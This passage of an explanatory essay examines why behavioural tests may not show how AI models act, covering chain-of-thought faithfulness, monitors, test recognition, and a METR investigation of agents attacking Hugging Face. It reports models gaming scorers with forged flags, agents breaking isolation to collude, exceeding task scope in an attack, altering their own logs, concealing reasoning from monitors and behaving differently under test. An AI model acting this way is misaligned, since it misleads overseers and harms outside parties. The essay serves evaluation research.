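But old-fashioned machines could also detect a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Regulators could then require an explanation from engineers who knew what the software did.

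The developer of a large language model may not know how it will behave either. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training, and nobody can read them the way engineers read a program. Users can also type almost anything, and developers replace models every few months.

### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes as working steps before it answers or acts, is also output. It can omit something that influenced the answer, so it may not reveal the mechanism.

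Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that the user favoured a particular answer, information in the question's metadata, and information that the model should not have had. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail did not indicate completeness. In a further experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

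Young repeated the hint test with 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. The models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, so the low figures for the first two models don't hold for all. The rates also depend on how the answers are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models may not be real.

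What a user can learn also depends on whether the interface shows the chain of thought. By a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young infers that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though the gap may arise because short answers leave out most of the working anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses the information.

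*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might make a model consider an answer it would have overlooked, and the model might then find a sound argument for it. The written argument may be a genuine part of how the model reached the answer, but counting mentions of the hint would wrongly score it as a failure. The objection weakens any claim that 25 per cent measures how much of the reasoning is genuine. It doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know that the user's opinion affected a diagnosis.

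A supervisor may not need a complete account. It may be enough that someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second AI model acted as the monitor and saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both. OpenAI scored the monitor on how many bad cases it detected and how many harmless cases it passed, so flagging everything would have scored no better than flagging nothing. Monitors that read Astra's chain of thought generally did worse than those that read Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the relevant evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was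 longer.

Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one task, this was because Astra concealed confidential figures less skilfully, so the result gives little reason for confidence. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra also followed instructions about what the chain should look like 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to make it misleading.

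OpenAI adds that the evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and a sensitive monitor with access to the full record caught nearly all the sabotage in one set of tests. These qualifications are substantial, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. But OpenAI also justifies the release by pointing out that Astra behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. That argument assumes that Astra behaves the same way outside the tests.

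### When a model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on area under the curve, which measures how well they ranked tests above real use. Guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three closed model families, newer models scored higher than older ones.

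Part of this result could come from the choice of records, because the test set contained relatively more chats and fewer agent tasks. But calling every chat a test would score only about 0.6, so that difference can't explain the result by itself. The researchers also found that how test-like a real-use record seemed depended on which model had produced it, which can change the ranking of models. They measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can may not consider the question otherwise.

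Chains of thought show that models sometimes recognise a possible test without being prompted. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had Astra and Sol each complete the next step in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work. In artificial scenarios run by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, the rate for Astra was 41.1 per cent with a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent with the highest. Because of these rates and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

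These percentages may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models with public weights and found that all of them distinguished tests from real use at some stage of processing.

How far recognition can distort a result depends on how different the test is from real use. If a case is equally likely to be either, then for any behaviour:

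largest possible difference between test and use = 2 × best possible accuracy − 1

The best possible accuracy is how often someone who made perfect use of everything the system sees could tell a test from real use. If it is 55 per cent, the rate of a harmful action can differ between the two by at most 10 percentage points, so an action that occurs in 1 per cent of tests could occur in at most 11 per cent of real cases. At 80 per cent, it could occur in up to 61 per cent. Santos-Grueiro derives a similar limit from information theory. The limit is a reason to make tests more realistic, but an evaluator can't be sure of the best possible accuracy, because a future model may notice clues that today's models miss.

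The evidence is less clear on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of models with public weights. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol after the researchers excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test. This makes recognition a less likely explanation for Astra's better behaviour, although recognising a test without mentioning it could still contribute.

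Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the attacks would be weaker evidence that it would attack real companies. The institute doesn't yet know whether that was the case.

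OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a different test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope. Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. An evaluator who had seen only that result would not have expected 60 attacks in 499 runs of the institute's test, which used different tasks and instructions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. This leaves the developer without an answer, but it is more useful than a pass from a model that may have known it was being tested.

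### Training on approval

Training an AI model on people's approval can also reward errors that reviewers don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that reviewers with limited time accepted a model's incorrect answers more often after the model had been trained this way, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

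An evaluator who counted approvals would have seen this as an improvement. Comparing the approved answers with an independent answer key revealed the problem.

### Evidence from beyond the interface

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than submit inputs and read outputs. They wanted auditors to have access to a model's weights and internal activity, and to information about how the developer built it, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

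An engineer might settle the question for Tools A and B by finding the instruction in the code that reads the scanner's model number. A neural network has no such line of code. Researchers can instead look for patterns in its internal activity that accompany a particular condition, such as being tested, then change those patterns and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. An ordinary behavioural test would not have shown that difference.

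Training records could show that the developer rewarded a behaviour, or that no training scan came from the newer scanner. Action logs record what a system did in far more situations than a test can cover, including real ones, and they can show the steps behind an acceptable result. But they contain only behaviour that has already occurred, so they can't rule out a difference that hasn't appeared yet.

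### What the records of the Hugging Face attack revealed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

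The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to break into a program through a specified weakness and submit a piece of data called a flag as proof. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Some agents worked out how to produce valid flags without completing the task, and METR understands that the scorer would have accepted them. A manager who saw only the scores could have mistaken these for successes.

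The records showed that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained the flag. In their chains of thought, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and gave helping the other agents as a reason for joining. Someone who saw only one agent's score could not have inferred any of this, and the motive would have been hard to infer even from the agents' actions.

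Chains of thought were therefore very informative here, despite the poor results in the hint experiments. This may be because a multi-day attack takes planning, and the agents did much of it in writing, whereas a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. If so, Astra's increased ability to do tasks without written reasoning matters more than its failure to mention hints.

The records had weaknesses too. Many agents considered altering the logs of their own actions, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they had altered some parts. The alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. To check for missing data, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents that sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although many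 transcripts lacked some activity.

The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one described a deceptive action too charitably. METR did not catch the model lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie. Like the reviewers in the previous section, the investigators relied on an AI to summarise work they couldn't check in full.

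They also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI set the period under investigation, supplied the data and could redact the report, though METR stated that every redaction important to its conclusions was marked. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later provided a much broader set, and METR substantially revised its findings. The investigation did not cover the causes in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. It accepts that this could take weeks or months.

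### Are people any different?

One might object that this standard is unfair to machines. Nobody inspects a surgeon's brain before letting her operate, even though she too may behave differently when an examiner is watching. The identification argument also applies to her, because two surgeons could pass the same exams and act differently in an emergency that neither has faced.

Certainty is unavailable in both cases, as the objection says, but a hospital has better grounds for its assumptions about a surgeon. She learns and tires much as other people do, so experience with thousands of other surgeons helps predict how she will perform. The hospital also knows how she trained, can ask former colleagues about years of ordinary work, and can expect her to care about her licence. A new AI model has no comparable history, and its errors may not resemble a person's. It can also run as thousands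 of copies with the same hidden fault, whereas one surgeon's fault affects only her own patients.

Evidence from inside a model also needs interpretation. Santos-Grueiro favours collecting such evidence but notes that researchers still can't establish whether an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment or to a superficial rule that happens to work in the test. A detector based on internal activity would need validation like any other measure. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, fewer than 2 per cent of its flags will be correct.

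Even those error rates are hard to establish, because researchers need cases in which they already know what the model was doing. One approach is to train the condition into a model deliberately. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that leaves a recognisable marker in its output when it detects a test, often without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Researchers can then check other methods of detecting this recognition against the marker in each case. This is the internal counterpart of planting an error, and it has the same weakness, because a method that finds a condition researchers trained into a model may still miss one that arose unintentionally.
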